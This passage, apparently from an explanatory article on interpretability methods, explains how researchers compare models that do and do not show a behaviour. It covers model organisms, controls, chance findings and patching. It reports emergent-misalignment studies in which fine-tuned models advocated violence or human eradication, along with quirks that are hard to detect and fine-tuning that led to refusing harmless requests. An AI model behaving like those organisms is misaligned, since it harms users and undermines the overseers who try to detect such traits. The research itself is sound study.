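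When few models show a behaviour, a first test that uses few prompts can produce a large share of false positives. Suppose the test correctly identifies all 20 positive models but also wrongly flags 1% of the 1,980 negative ones. About half of the flagged models would then be false positives. Retesting those 40 models with many more prompts takes little compute and would remove most of the errors. The sampled negatives need the same retest, because the first test may have missed a model that shows the behaviour once in 10,000 answers.

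When a behaviour appears during training, the choice of controls also depends on when it appeared. In the Nurses' Health Study, a suitable control for a woman diagnosed in 1985 is a woman who was still free of the disease in 1985, even if she developed it later. Excluding women who developed it later can bias the estimate. Likewise, if a training run first shows a behaviour at update 5,000, its controls should come from all the runs that lacked the behaviour at that point, including those that acquired it afterwards.

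Sampling can't help if there are almost no positive models to find. The researcher would then have to train some deliberately.

### Comparing answers from one model

A researcher with a single model can collect answers that show a rare behaviour and answers that don't, then compare the activations that produced them. Angell and colleagues used a similar contrast, between safe and unsafe examples, to steer their altered models towards harmful answers.

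The steering result helps with the production question, because changing the activations changed the behaviour. It doesn't explain why another model behaves differently. Both groups of answers come from the same weights, so comparing them can't reveal a part that is always present in this model or always missing from it. A model that almost never gives a harmful answer might respond to the same kind of steering.

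The comparison is also harder to interpret if every answer responds to the same prompt. The activations just before the first token of the answer are the same each time, because the weights and the input are the same. The answers diverge only when the software picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities. After that, the activations differ partly because the model is processing different text. A contrast between complete answers may therefore reflect the consequences of a harmful opening rather than what made that opening possible.

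Suppose one model shows the behaviour once in 1,000 answers and another once in a million. To find out why, a researcher can give both models the same prompt and compare the probabilities they assign to answer openings that lead to the behaviour. This works even if the second model has never shown the behaviour in a test.

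## Can researchers build the models they need?

Researchers who cannot find enough positive models can make their own. They take a model that lacks the behaviour, fine-tune a copy until the behaviour appears, and use the original as the negative model. They call the fine-tuned model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed for experiments.

The two models share an architecture, a tokeniser and nearly all of their training, so they match far more closely than a Llama and a Qwen model do. The researchers also know which training examples produced the behaviour. They still have to find the mechanism, which may differ from the one in models that develop the behaviour naturally. A model that starts to flatter its users after months of varied training may do so through different internal steps from one trained for an hour to imitate flattery.

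*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes three tests for a model organism, all relative to the base model. The organism should reliably show the behaviour in the situations meant to elicit it. It should remain about as capable as the base model. On unrelated prompts, its text and activations should not contain obvious, unrealistic signs of the training. An organism that can no longer hold a conversation fails the second test. Like the GPT-2 runs that Oskin excluded, it is a poor guide to healthy models.

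### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Many model organisms show emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that, when asked questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated human eradication.

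Models fine-tuned on insecure code often gave incoherent answers to general questions. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), later groups dealt with this by creating harmful datasets on other subjects. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) used datasets on bad medical advice, extreme sports and risky financial advice.

The effect appears across model families and sizes, and Domingues and colleagues note that a single "rank-1 adapter" can produce it. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that researchers train while leaving the original weights alone. A rank-1 adapter changes one weight matrix $W$ to

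$$W' = W + b\,a^\top$$

where $a$ and $b$ are vectors. The altered layer measures how far its input points along $a$ and adds a proportional amount of $b$ to its output. Every difference between such an organism and its ancestor starts from those two vectors, which makes the search for a cause much smaller.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives typical rates of misaligned answers for organisms trained on these three subjects. On 168 prompts outside the training subjects, with eight answers to each, the rate was 26.8% for the medical organism, 27.3% for the sports organism and 34.5% for the finance organism. An internal difference between the finance organism and the other two might therefore reflect how often it gives misaligned answers rather than what it was trained on.

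### Fine-tuning a second copy on harmless data

Any fine-tuning changes a model, so a model organism differs from its ancestor in ways unrelated to the behaviour. A second copy that went through the same fine-tuning without the harmful content is a better negative model than the ancestor. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, made such pairs from 12 open models in four families. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 unfinished sentences. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code continued with "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

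A language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table gives the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's, for two seeds. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gap.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
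| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Only the first two models showed the behaviour with both seeds, and the seven models not listed did not show it with either. Labels near the threshold are uncertain, since a gap of 0.99 did not count as showing the behaviour for Llama but a gap of 1.02 did for Qwen. The last three models could each supply a positive and a negative run that differ only in seed, but further testing would have to confirm that the negative run lacks the behaviour.

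Schreiber and Goldstein also tested checkpoints from the 40 fine-tuning updates. With the first seed, the two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 had not yet diverged at update 8, although the insecure copy had already learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, the last checkpoint without a significant gap had at least 90% of the skill. Such a checkpoint may be a better negative model for explaining the broad misbehaviour than either the ancestor or the secure copy, because it has already learned the narrow task.

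### Why some models resist

The gap tended to be larger in larger models (a correlation of 0.67), and only models with more than 200 billion weights showed the behaviour with both seeds. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested each for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and discrimination. If a model shows a behaviour at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, its shift is

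$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A model whose rate rises from 20% to 60% has a shift of 0.5, because that is half of the largest possible increase, from 20% to the worst rate of 100%. The numbers in the models' names are their sizes in billions of weights.

| Model | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
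| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

These results conflict less than they seem to. None of these eight models comes close to 200 billion weights, and insecure code was only one of the 13 datasets. But Schreiber and Goldstein found an even stronger correlation with size (0.90) when they used medical data, so the choice of data cannot fully explain the difference. In both studies, the larger models also differed from the smaller ones in family and training, so neither study isolates the effect of size.

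Researchers should examine the two extreme models more closely before treating them as a positive and a negative case. Ministral lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B may have resisted because the fine-tuning reached less of it. Only 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary attention, and the adapters did not touch the part that moves information between tokens in the other 48. A researcher who searched this model for a protective mechanism might find nothing more than that. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one seed.

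An overall rate of misbehaviour can be accurate without showing what kind of misbehaviour a model has learned. Most studies measure emergent misalignment with the same few questions from Betley and colleagues. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that scored identically on eight of these questions, and in 68% of the pairs at least one of the eight behaviours differed by more than 0.20. Models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions, but their discrimination shift averaged 0.18. A model that passes the usual test may therefore be a positive model for a behaviour the test doesn't measure.

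Superficial features of the training data matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to undo misalignment almost at once, but the researchers later traced most of this effect to response length. After they equalised the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A control dataset should therefore match the harmful one in response length and format as well as subject.

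### Traces of narrow training

A model organism can behave as intended and still be unusual internally. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues examined 33 organisms, including six from Turner and colleagues. Others had been trained to treat false facts as true or to play a word-guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

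Minder and colleagues ran each organism and its ancestor on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text and recorded activations from the middle layer. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference over the $N$ passages:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{organism}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{ancestor}}_{i,j}\right)$$

They then steered the organism with this vector while it answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the finance organism produced a pitch for high-growth stocks. The researchers also gave such results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each organism had been trained on. The agent identified the general subject or aim for 91% of the organisms with only five questions to the models. An agent without these results managed 39%, even with 50 questions.

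Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, because every training example has the same subject and a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this in organisms with false beliefs, they replaced the activations' component along $\bar{\delta}_j$ with the ancestor's component. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models, and loss on ordinary text fell in two of them, as would be expected from overfitting.

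Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind. Such traces are a problem for the difference question because the most obvious difference between an organism and its ancestor may be the subject of the training data rather than the cause of the behaviour. Training a control on sound financial advice should leave a similar trace to training an organism on risky advice, so comparing those two models would remove most of the trace.

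Another remedy is to mix in unrelated data. Minder and colleagues added ordinary web text to 40,000 documents containing false facts. One ordinary text for every ten documents greatly reduced the trace, and two for every document brought the steering results close to normal. But the training also instilled the false facts less strongly, especially in one organism based on Llama 3.2 1B, so the trace may have weakened partly because the behaviour was weaker.

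### The model organism lottery

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects by holding the expression rate constant. They gave models three harmless quirks: believing eight false facts about baking cakes (for example, that the oven should be at 450°F), favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and two base models with about a billion weights each, OLMo2-1B and Google's Gemma-3-1B.

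| Training material | Versions |
|---|---|
| Transcripts of answers that show the quirk | With and without unrelated data |
| Documents that imply the quirk, such as news articles and advertisements | With and without unrelated data |
| Preference pairs: two answers to a prompt, with the one that shows the quirk labelled as better | With and without unrelated data |
| OLMo's original 378,000 or so preference pairs, with less than 2.5% changed or added to favour the quirk | One, called "integrated" |

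The integrated method is meant to resemble how a quirk might arise by accident in a developer's own training. Combining three quirks, seven methods and two base models gives 42 organisms. Another 14 repeat the cake organisms with the data in a different order, and five repeat the submarine organisms with newly generated data, for a total of 61.

Szablewski and colleagues matched expression rates by adjusting the learning rate and amount of training until organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They checked the match on 435 new prompts, with another language model as judge. The rates were around 30% for cakes, 12% for Italian food and 75% for submarines. Almost all the organisms were within six percentage points of the integrated version. At a rate of 30%, 435 prompts give a standard error of about 2.2 points per model, so a much closer match would be hard to verify.

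They also tested 1,000 unrelated prompts, on which the organisms in the main analysis showed their quirk at most 1% of the time. They excluded the submarine organisms trained on documents, because a language model could often guess the quirk of the OLMo versions from ordinary answers alone.

Getting the models to express a quirk equally often took very different amounts of training. The integrated OLMo model and the one trained only on documents both favoured Italian food in 11.5% of answers, but the first had trained on 378,301 examples and the second on 224. The negative models also showed the quirks to some extent. Before this training, OLMo already mentioned submarines in 21% of its answers about military subjects.

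### Which organisms were hardest to interpret

Szablewski and colleagues tried to uncover the quirks with four methods: steering, activation oracles, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. Minder and colleagues had also used steering. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The logit lens converts an activation into probabilities for the next token, skipping the remaining layers, and the Jacobian lens is a refinement of it. For steering and the oracles, a language model that did not know the quirk had to infer it from the results.

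With these two methods, the integrated version was the hardest or second hardest to interpret for essentially every quirk and both base models. Organisms made by distillation, in which a "student" model trains on answers written by a "teacher", were often harder still. The teacher was either one of the organisms or a base model given written instructions to show the quirk. The researchers trained 96 students, always from a different base model than the teacher's, because a student that shares its teacher's base can absorb traits from seemingly unrelated data. They also matched the students' expression rates.

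Activation oracles revealed the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original organisms but only 16.3% in students of those organisms. Among students, the rate was 28.9% when the teacher had been trained on transcripts, 21.7% when it had been trained on documents and 5.6% when it had been trained on preference pairs. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data often has an unnatural style, which leaves traces in the teacher but not in a student trained only on the teacher's ordinary answers. Students of instructed teachers were much easier to interpret, though some also showed the quirk in unrelated answers.

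The ranking of training methods also changed with the quirk. For the next table, the logit lens was applied to the difference between each OLMo organism and its ancestor, and the figures are the average probability it assigned to words related to the quirk. Each figure is the higher of the results for the last two layers, and all the organisms were trained without added unrelated data.

| Training material | Cakes | Italian food | Submarines |
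|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated preference pairs | 0.20% | 0.27% | 3.4% |
| Separate preference pairs | 0.07% | 0.11% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts | 0.04% | 0.02% | 68.7% |
| Documents | 2.4% | 0.02% | excluded |

Training on transcripts produced the most readable submarine organism and the least readable cake organism. Some of the smallest values are probably noise, but a researcher who tested the logit lens only on the transcript-trained submarine organism would have greatly overrated it. The ranking also sometimes changed with the base model, and regenerating the submarine data generally made the quirk harder to find. The order of the data made little difference, but the researchers varied it only for the cake quirk, which was hard to detect anyway.

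Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated data did not reliably help. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four. Minder and colleagues, by contrast, found a large, consistent effect, perhaps because they let the behaviour weaken as they added ordinary data. The studies also used different model organisms and methods, and about 36% of one dataset that Szablewski and colleagues mixed in was duplicates, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

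### Comparing with an ancestor or a sibling

The negative model made a large difference to these results. In the last layer of the transcript-trained submarine organism, words related to the quirk received 68.7% of the probability when the researchers subtracted the ancestor's activations, and about 0.001% when they examined the organism alone.

Szablewski and colleagues tried two kinds of negative model. The ancestor was a checkpoint from before the preference training. The sibling started from that checkpoint and went through the ordinary preference training, without the quirk and with the data in a different order. Let $T$ be the effect of ordinary training on the organism's activations, $T'$ its effect on the sibling's, and $Q$ the effect of the quirk data. If these effects simply add up, then

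$$\text{organism} - \text{ancestor} = T + Q$$

$$\text{organism} - \text{sibling} = Q + (T - T')$$

Comparing the organism with its ancestor mixes the effects of the quirk with those of everything else the organism has learned since. Comparing it with the sibling removes most of the effects of ordinary training but leaves the chance differences between two runs. A researcher can estimate the size of those differences by training a second sibling and comparing it with the first.

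The choice of comparison model often made little difference to results from activation oracles and steering, but it made a large difference to results from the logit lens. The sibling is usually the better choice for the difference question, especially if the organism received a lot of ordinary training along with the quirk. Schreiber and Goldstein's secure-code models serve a similar purpose, as do the controls that Domingues and colleagues trained on the same prompts with harmless answers. Those controls showed almost no misalignment, which confirms that the harmful answers caused the misalignment in the other models.

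### Controls for a built population

Suppose a researcher wants to explain flattery and has no natural examples. Two base models, three training methods and three seeds would give 18 organisms. Each needs a control trained on the same prompts for the same number of updates, but with honest answers. Each training method needs its own controls because organisms with equal expression rates may have needed very different amounts of training. The 36 runs need not take much compute. Fine-tuning a billion-weight model took Szablewski and colleagues about half an hour on one GPU, though an integrated run took about four hours on four GPUs.

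The researcher would adjust the training until all 18 organisms flatter equally often on the same prompts, and check that the controls do not. Repeating this at a higher rate would show whether a mechanism grows stronger with the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues did not do this, so they could not tell whether the submarine organisms were easier to interpret because they showed their quirk more often or because of the quirk itself.

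An internal difference that appears only in organisms trained on transcripts is probably a by-product of that method. A difference that separates organisms from controls under all three methods and in both base models is a much better candidate for the cause of flattery. However, the two base models cover only two lineages, and all 18 organisms are artificial. If researchers later find even one model that flatters without being trained to, they should look for the same difference in it before applying the explanation to other such models.

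## When is a difference between models a cause?

Suppose a researcher finds an internal part, M, in every model that can multiply and in none that can't. M may cause the multiplication. M may also result from the multiplication, because once a model can work out products, training can build later parts that use them. Or the two may share a cause in training. Training on web pages full of worked arithmetic might teach a model both to multiply and to lay out equations, and a part that only lays out equations would then appear in the same models. Finally, M may match the behaviour by chance, which becomes likely when a researcher searches thousands of parts in a handful of models.

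### How many parts match by chance

Say that every part gets a continuous score in each model, such as the strength of an attention pattern. If a part's score has nothing to do with multiplication, every ranking of the models is equally likely. With five positive and five negative models, there are

$$\binom{10}{5} = 252$$

possible sets of five top-ranked models, and only one of them consists of exactly the positive models. An unrelated part therefore ranks all the positives above all the negatives once in 252 times. A search through 10,000 independent parts would give about 40 false finds, or 80 if the researcher also accepts parts that rank every negative model above every positive one.

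| Positive models | Negative models | Chance of a perfect match | False finds among 10,000 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 in 252 | 40 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 in 3,003 | 3 |
| 5 | 20 | 1 in 53,130 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 in 184,756 | 0.05 |

Extra negative models help a lot, which is useful when positive models are scarce. When both kinds are easy to find, an even split works better, as the last row shows.

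These figures assume that the models are independent, but models from the same family are not. Dependence between the parts matters less, because it leaves the average number of false finds unchanged. It does make them cluster, so one search may turn up very few and another several hundred.

A researcher can allow for both problems by shuffling the labels "positive" and "negative" among the models and repeating the whole search. If the true labels yield 45 matching parts and shuffled labels yield 40 on average, the search has found very little. When models are related, the researcher needs to shuffle labels only within each family. In the earlier example of 20 models from two families, M never varied within a family, so it would fit every such shuffle as well as it fits the true labels, and the test would correctly find no evidence for M.

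### Null tests and the dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that appeared to respond. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems and proposes comparing each finding with what the same method finds in randomised networks.

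Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ measure how well an explanation fits the trained model, and let $T_b$ be the same measure for the explanation that the method produces from random network $b$. With $B$ random networks, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

where $\#$ counts the random networks that do at least as well as the trained one. The researchers applied this test to probes on BERT. Probes on every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomised copies. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. This does not mean that the other layers lack the information. Much of it is already present in the embeddings and survives a pass through random layers, so the test measures what the trained layers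 add.

With $B$ random networks, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is just under 0.05 for 20 networks and about 0.01 for 100. That is low enough to test a single hypothesis, but in a search through 10,000 parts, about 99 unrelated ones would reach the smallest p-value possible with 100 random networks.

Beating a random network is also a low standard for the difference question. As with Heap and colleagues' random transformers, almost anything training produces will set the trained model apart. *The Dead Salmons* lists partly trained checkpoints among the alternatives. A checkpoint from just before a model learned to multiply would be a much harder test.

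### What each kind of evidence supports

Once chance is an unlikely explanation, the remaining readings of M differ in what they predict about interventions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and uses refusal as an example. If a probe can predict refusals from a model's activations, the two are associated. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, that is evidence from an intervention. A counterfactual claim is about a single case, for example that the model complied with a particular harmful request but would have refused if the activations had been different.

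The same levels apply to M.

| Level | Claim about M | What the claim leaves open about other models |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Models with M multiply more often than models without it | Whether giving M to a model would help it multiply |
| Intervention | Removing M from these models lowers their accuracy on these problems | Whether models outside the test multiply by another route |
| Counterfactual | This failing model would have multiplied if it had developed M | Whether other failing models fail for the same reason |

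If the models are a fair sample of a population, M still helps predict which other models in that population can multiply, whatever the reason for the association. But the difference question is counterfactual when it is about one failing model, and evidence from a lower level does not settle it.

Joshi and colleagues classify activation patching as an intervention and say that counterfactual claims also need a model of what stays fixed. This requirement seems easier to meet inside a single trained network than they suggest. The same prompt and weights give the same computation every time, so a researcher can rerun it with one signal changed and see what would have happened. The requirement is much harder to meet for training, because any change that makes M form early also alters what the network learns afterwards.

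A pilot study compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for each. About half of the claims allowed a reading stronger than the evidence supported. The study attributes this to unsettled terminology, since a word like "encodes" can describe either a correlation or a cause, and does not take it as a sign that the findings are wrong.

Carrying a result to another model requires a separate argument. In causal inference, the theory of transportability covers when this is justified, based on whether the two settings differ in anything that affects the result. For example, removing M may ruin multiplication in one model but have no effect in another that has a spare copy of M. Joshi and colleagues note that interpretability research has largely not adopted these tools.

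### Removing the part from positive models

The obvious first experiment is to ablate M in each positive model. If M only results from multiplication, or shares a cause with it, the model should still multiply without it. If its accuracy at multiplication falls, M probably contributes, provided that ablating random parts of the same size does less damage and that the model's other skills survive.

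A null result is harder to interpret because redundant pathways can compensate for the removal of one part, which McGrath and colleagues (2023) called the "hydra effect". *The Dead Salmons* gives a minimal example. A network receives an input $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Removing either part alone has no effect, but removing both fixes the output at 0.

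A standard circuit test cannot settle which parts matter here, because a circuit of $A$ alone, $B$ alone, or both together reproduces the network's output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$. This is a case of non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, and more of the same evidence would not help. But a different intervention, setting $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, changes the output to 1, which an explanation containing only $B$ would not predict. Setting $B$ to 1 instead has the same effect, so the right explanation includes both parts.

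A researcher who knew only that removing $A$ had no effect might wrongly conclude that $A$ is not a cause. Testing pairs of parts would reveal that $B$ is a backup, but a model with 1,000 attention heads has 499,500 pairs. Removing $A$ from additional positive models takes less work. If some of them developed $A$ without $B$, the behaviour will stop in those models. A part that matters in some positive models and seems useless in others may therefore be a cause with a backup.

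### Adding the part to negative models

Supplying M's signal to a model that fails to multiply tests more directly whether M explains the difference between the models. If the model then multiplies, the signal was all it lacked, at least on the problems tested. If it still fails, M may not be a cause, or the model may also lack the later steps that use M's output.

A successful intervention can mislead too, because forcing a signal may produce the behaviour by a route that the model never uses on its own. For example, the network with two copies could have a third part, $D$, that is 0 on every real input but would make the output 1 if it were ever 1. A researcher who forces $D$ to 1 sees the output become 1 and may conclude that $D$ is part of the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons* cites a more realistic version from Makelov and colleagues (2023), who found that patching a few directions in activation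 space can activate alternative pathways and so create the illusion of an explanation.

A simple ablation can't distinguish $D$ from the backup $B$, since removing either one alone changes nothing. If the researcher has already removed $A$, removing $B$ as well destroys the behaviour, while removing $D$ instead makes no difference. It also helps to check whether the forced signal has a value that positive models produce on ordinary prompts.

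### Moving signals between related models

The most natural source of such a signal is a positive model that processes the same prompt. This usually requires two models with the same architecture and a common ancestor, so that corresponding parts represent information in similar ways. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method as cross-model activation patching.

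"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms: A Case Study on Entity Tracking" examines how models keep track of which object is where. Each prompt describes seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q...") and ends with a phrase for the model to complete, such as "Box F contains the". Llama-7B, an early Meta model, answered 66% of the prompts correctly. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two copies of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic, each answered 82% correctly, although neither had been trained on the box task.

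The researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama that scored 66% on its own, with the outputs of all other heads replaced by averages. The same 72 heads scored 73% in Goat and 72% in FLoat, better than the whole of Llama but worse than the full fine-tuned models. When the researchers searched those two models again, they found circuits of 175 heads that included most of the original 72. Arithmetic training had therefore strengthened and extended a circuit that Llama already had.

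To find which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues ran Llama and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt and copied the outputs of one group of heads at a time from the fine-tuned model into Llama. Some heads in the circuit detect the position of the right object, others pass that position on, and "value fetcher" heads use it to retrieve the object. Copying the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama to the full accuracy of the fine-tuned models, and copying those of the heads that pass on the position also helped substantially.

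This shows that Llama can use the improved signals, but it is weaker evidence about where the improvement began. The value fetchers come last in the circuit, so their outputs already reflect every earlier improvement and contain the answer. Copying them is a little like giving Llama the name of the object. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes the general point that patching activations between models identifies where information takes effect during a run. Locating the source of a change requires exchanging weights instead.

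### Swapping in both directions

Later studies moved signals between models in both directions. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) describes replacing one layer's activations at a time between a base model and a copy trained on human preferences, then measuring how far each model favours the preferred answer. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, exchanged the entire KV cache, where a transformer's attention layers store information about each token for use in processing later ones. They fine-tuned three models on 12 tasks, then had each base model answer using the fine-tuned model's cache and each fine-tuned model answer using the base model's.

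| | Fine-tuned model loses the behaviour with the base model's cache | Fine-tuned model keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model gains the behaviour from the fine-tuned model's cache | Answering in German, refusing harmless requests, most cases of emergent misalignment | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
| Base model does not gain it | Misalignment in Qwen models when the exchange omits the last token of the prompt | Extracting data in a fixed format, parsing sentences |

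Each cell suggests a different explanation. In the top left, the cache is enough to produce the behaviour, and the fine-tuned model depends on it. In the top right, the cache is enough, but the fine-tuned model can also produce the behaviour another way. In the bottom left, the fine-tuned model needs its own cache, but the base model lacks something else as well. In the bottom right, the difference arises while the model writes its answer. Moving signals only from the fine-tuned model to the base model would not distinguish the two top cells.

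The pattern also suggests that a base model that answers in German as soon as it receives the right cache could already write German, and that fine-tuning changed only the conditions under which it does so. But the cell a behaviour falls in can depend on the training setup. With higher learning rates, or when training adjusted all the weights, behaviours such as answering in German moved towards the top right. In the sentence-parsing task, swapping the entire cache made the fine-tuned models fall into repetitive loops in 17–41% of their answers, so some of the apparent loss of skill may come from the swap itself.

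Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested whether a change in the late layers works without the changes that came before it. He split a base model and its fine-tuned descendant at about 60% of their depth and ran all four combinations of early and late layers. Let $Y(U, L)$ be the score for the descendant's preferred next token minus the score for the base model's, given early layers $U$ and late layers $L$. With $B$ for the base model and $D$ for the descendant, the interaction is

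$$C = \big[Y(U_D, L_D) - Y(U_D, L_B)\big] - \big[Y(U_B, L_D) - Y(U_B, L_B)\big]$$

If $C$ is zero, the new late layers have the same effect whichever early layers precede them. In five pairs of base models and assistants, switching to the assistant's late layers added an average of 2.44 points after the assistant's own early layers (multiplying the odds of the assistant's token by about 11), but only 0.76 points after the base model's (a factor of about two). Most of the late layers' effect therefore depended on changes in the early layers, and a test inside the assistant alone would have missed this dependence.

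This dependence varies with training. In a Llama model specialised in mathematics, the late layers added 3.43 points after the base model's early layers and 3.28 after its own, a difference small enough to be noise. Zhou then trained pairs of models to give identical answers in a requested format. One model in each pair learned from ordinary instructions, and the other from invented codes such as "::DAX::". The interaction was larger with the codes in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.6 points for Qwen3-4B and 4.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. Two positive models can therefore produce the same outputs with the computation split differently between early and late layers, and a signal that transfers from one may not transfer from the other. None of these hybrid runs is natural, because no training run ever joined those layers.

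### Changing what forms during training

A researcher can also change training so that M does or does not form, and check whether the behaviour changes with it. For example, one study added a loss that taught a small transformer to multiply, and another taught Llama the reasoning habits that closed its gap with Qwen on Countdown. Preventing M from forming, as Chen and colleagues did with grammatical attention, tests whether a model can learn the behaviour without it.

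Training experiments can also show whether M results from multiplication or only shares a cause with it. Ablation cannot distinguish these possibilities, because removing M leaves multiplication intact in both cases. For this experiment, the researcher would remove the multiplication problems from the training data and keep the other equations. If M still forms, it does not depend on multiplication.

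Training and patching can give conflicting results. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with intervals of up to 95 months. Its accuracy was 36.3%, which ordinary fine-tuning on the easier questions raised to 71.9%. The fine-tuning also sharpened an internal pattern in which numbers lie on circles, completing one turn every two, five, ten or more steps.

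To find out whether the pattern mattered, Todd and colleagues trained another copy only to place the starting month and the interval more precisely on such circles in layer 18. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, even though the model's answers were not scored during this training. But when they copied only the sharpened circles into the original model, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%, no better than when they copied random directions. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most recovered most of the improvement.

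If they had done only the training experiment, they might have concluded that the original model failed because its circles were blurred. The patching result makes that very unlikely to be the whole explanation. Training towards sharper circles evidently changed something else, and the improvement seems to depend on it. The circles may still be part of the cause if they work only together with whatever else changed, much as Zhou's late layers often needed the earlier ones. The same doubt applies to any experiment that trains a part into a model, because the training can also alter other weights.

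### Testing on models held out from the search

A researcher who has used ten models to find M should test it on models not used in the search. Suppose that a search through 10,000 parts in five positive and five negative models produced 40 false finds. In five new models of each kind, each false find would again have a one in 252 chance of matching perfectly, so on average only 0.16 of the 40 would pass. Searching all 20 models at once would leave even fewer, about 0.05, but that figure accounts only for the number of parts searched. Held-out models also guard against the effects of choosing which layer to examine, how to define M and where to set the pass mark. Researchers often make these choices after seeing the results, and nobody can count them reliably.

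Some of the new models should come from lineages that were absent from the search. If too few models show the behaviour to set any aside, the researcher can train model organisms afterwards.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretations should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They say many causal claims fall short because an intervention affects several behaviours at once, works on some inputs but not on similar ones, or does no better than an intervention on a different feature. They cite a refusal feature that researchers found using chat transcripts, which did not carry over to ordinary web text in the same model. The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment. Its requirement for a stable causal unit may be too strict if the unit is a particular attention head, because heads in Pythia models swapped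 roles while the overall algorithm stayed much the same.

Held-out models let a researcher test a falsifiable claim about M. Before examining them, the researcher would write down how to recognise M, predict from its presence which models can multiply, and say how far accuracy should fall when M is ablated and rise when a related model supplies its signal. If an exception leads the researcher to revise the explanation, the new version needs a fresh set of models, because the old ones informed the revision.
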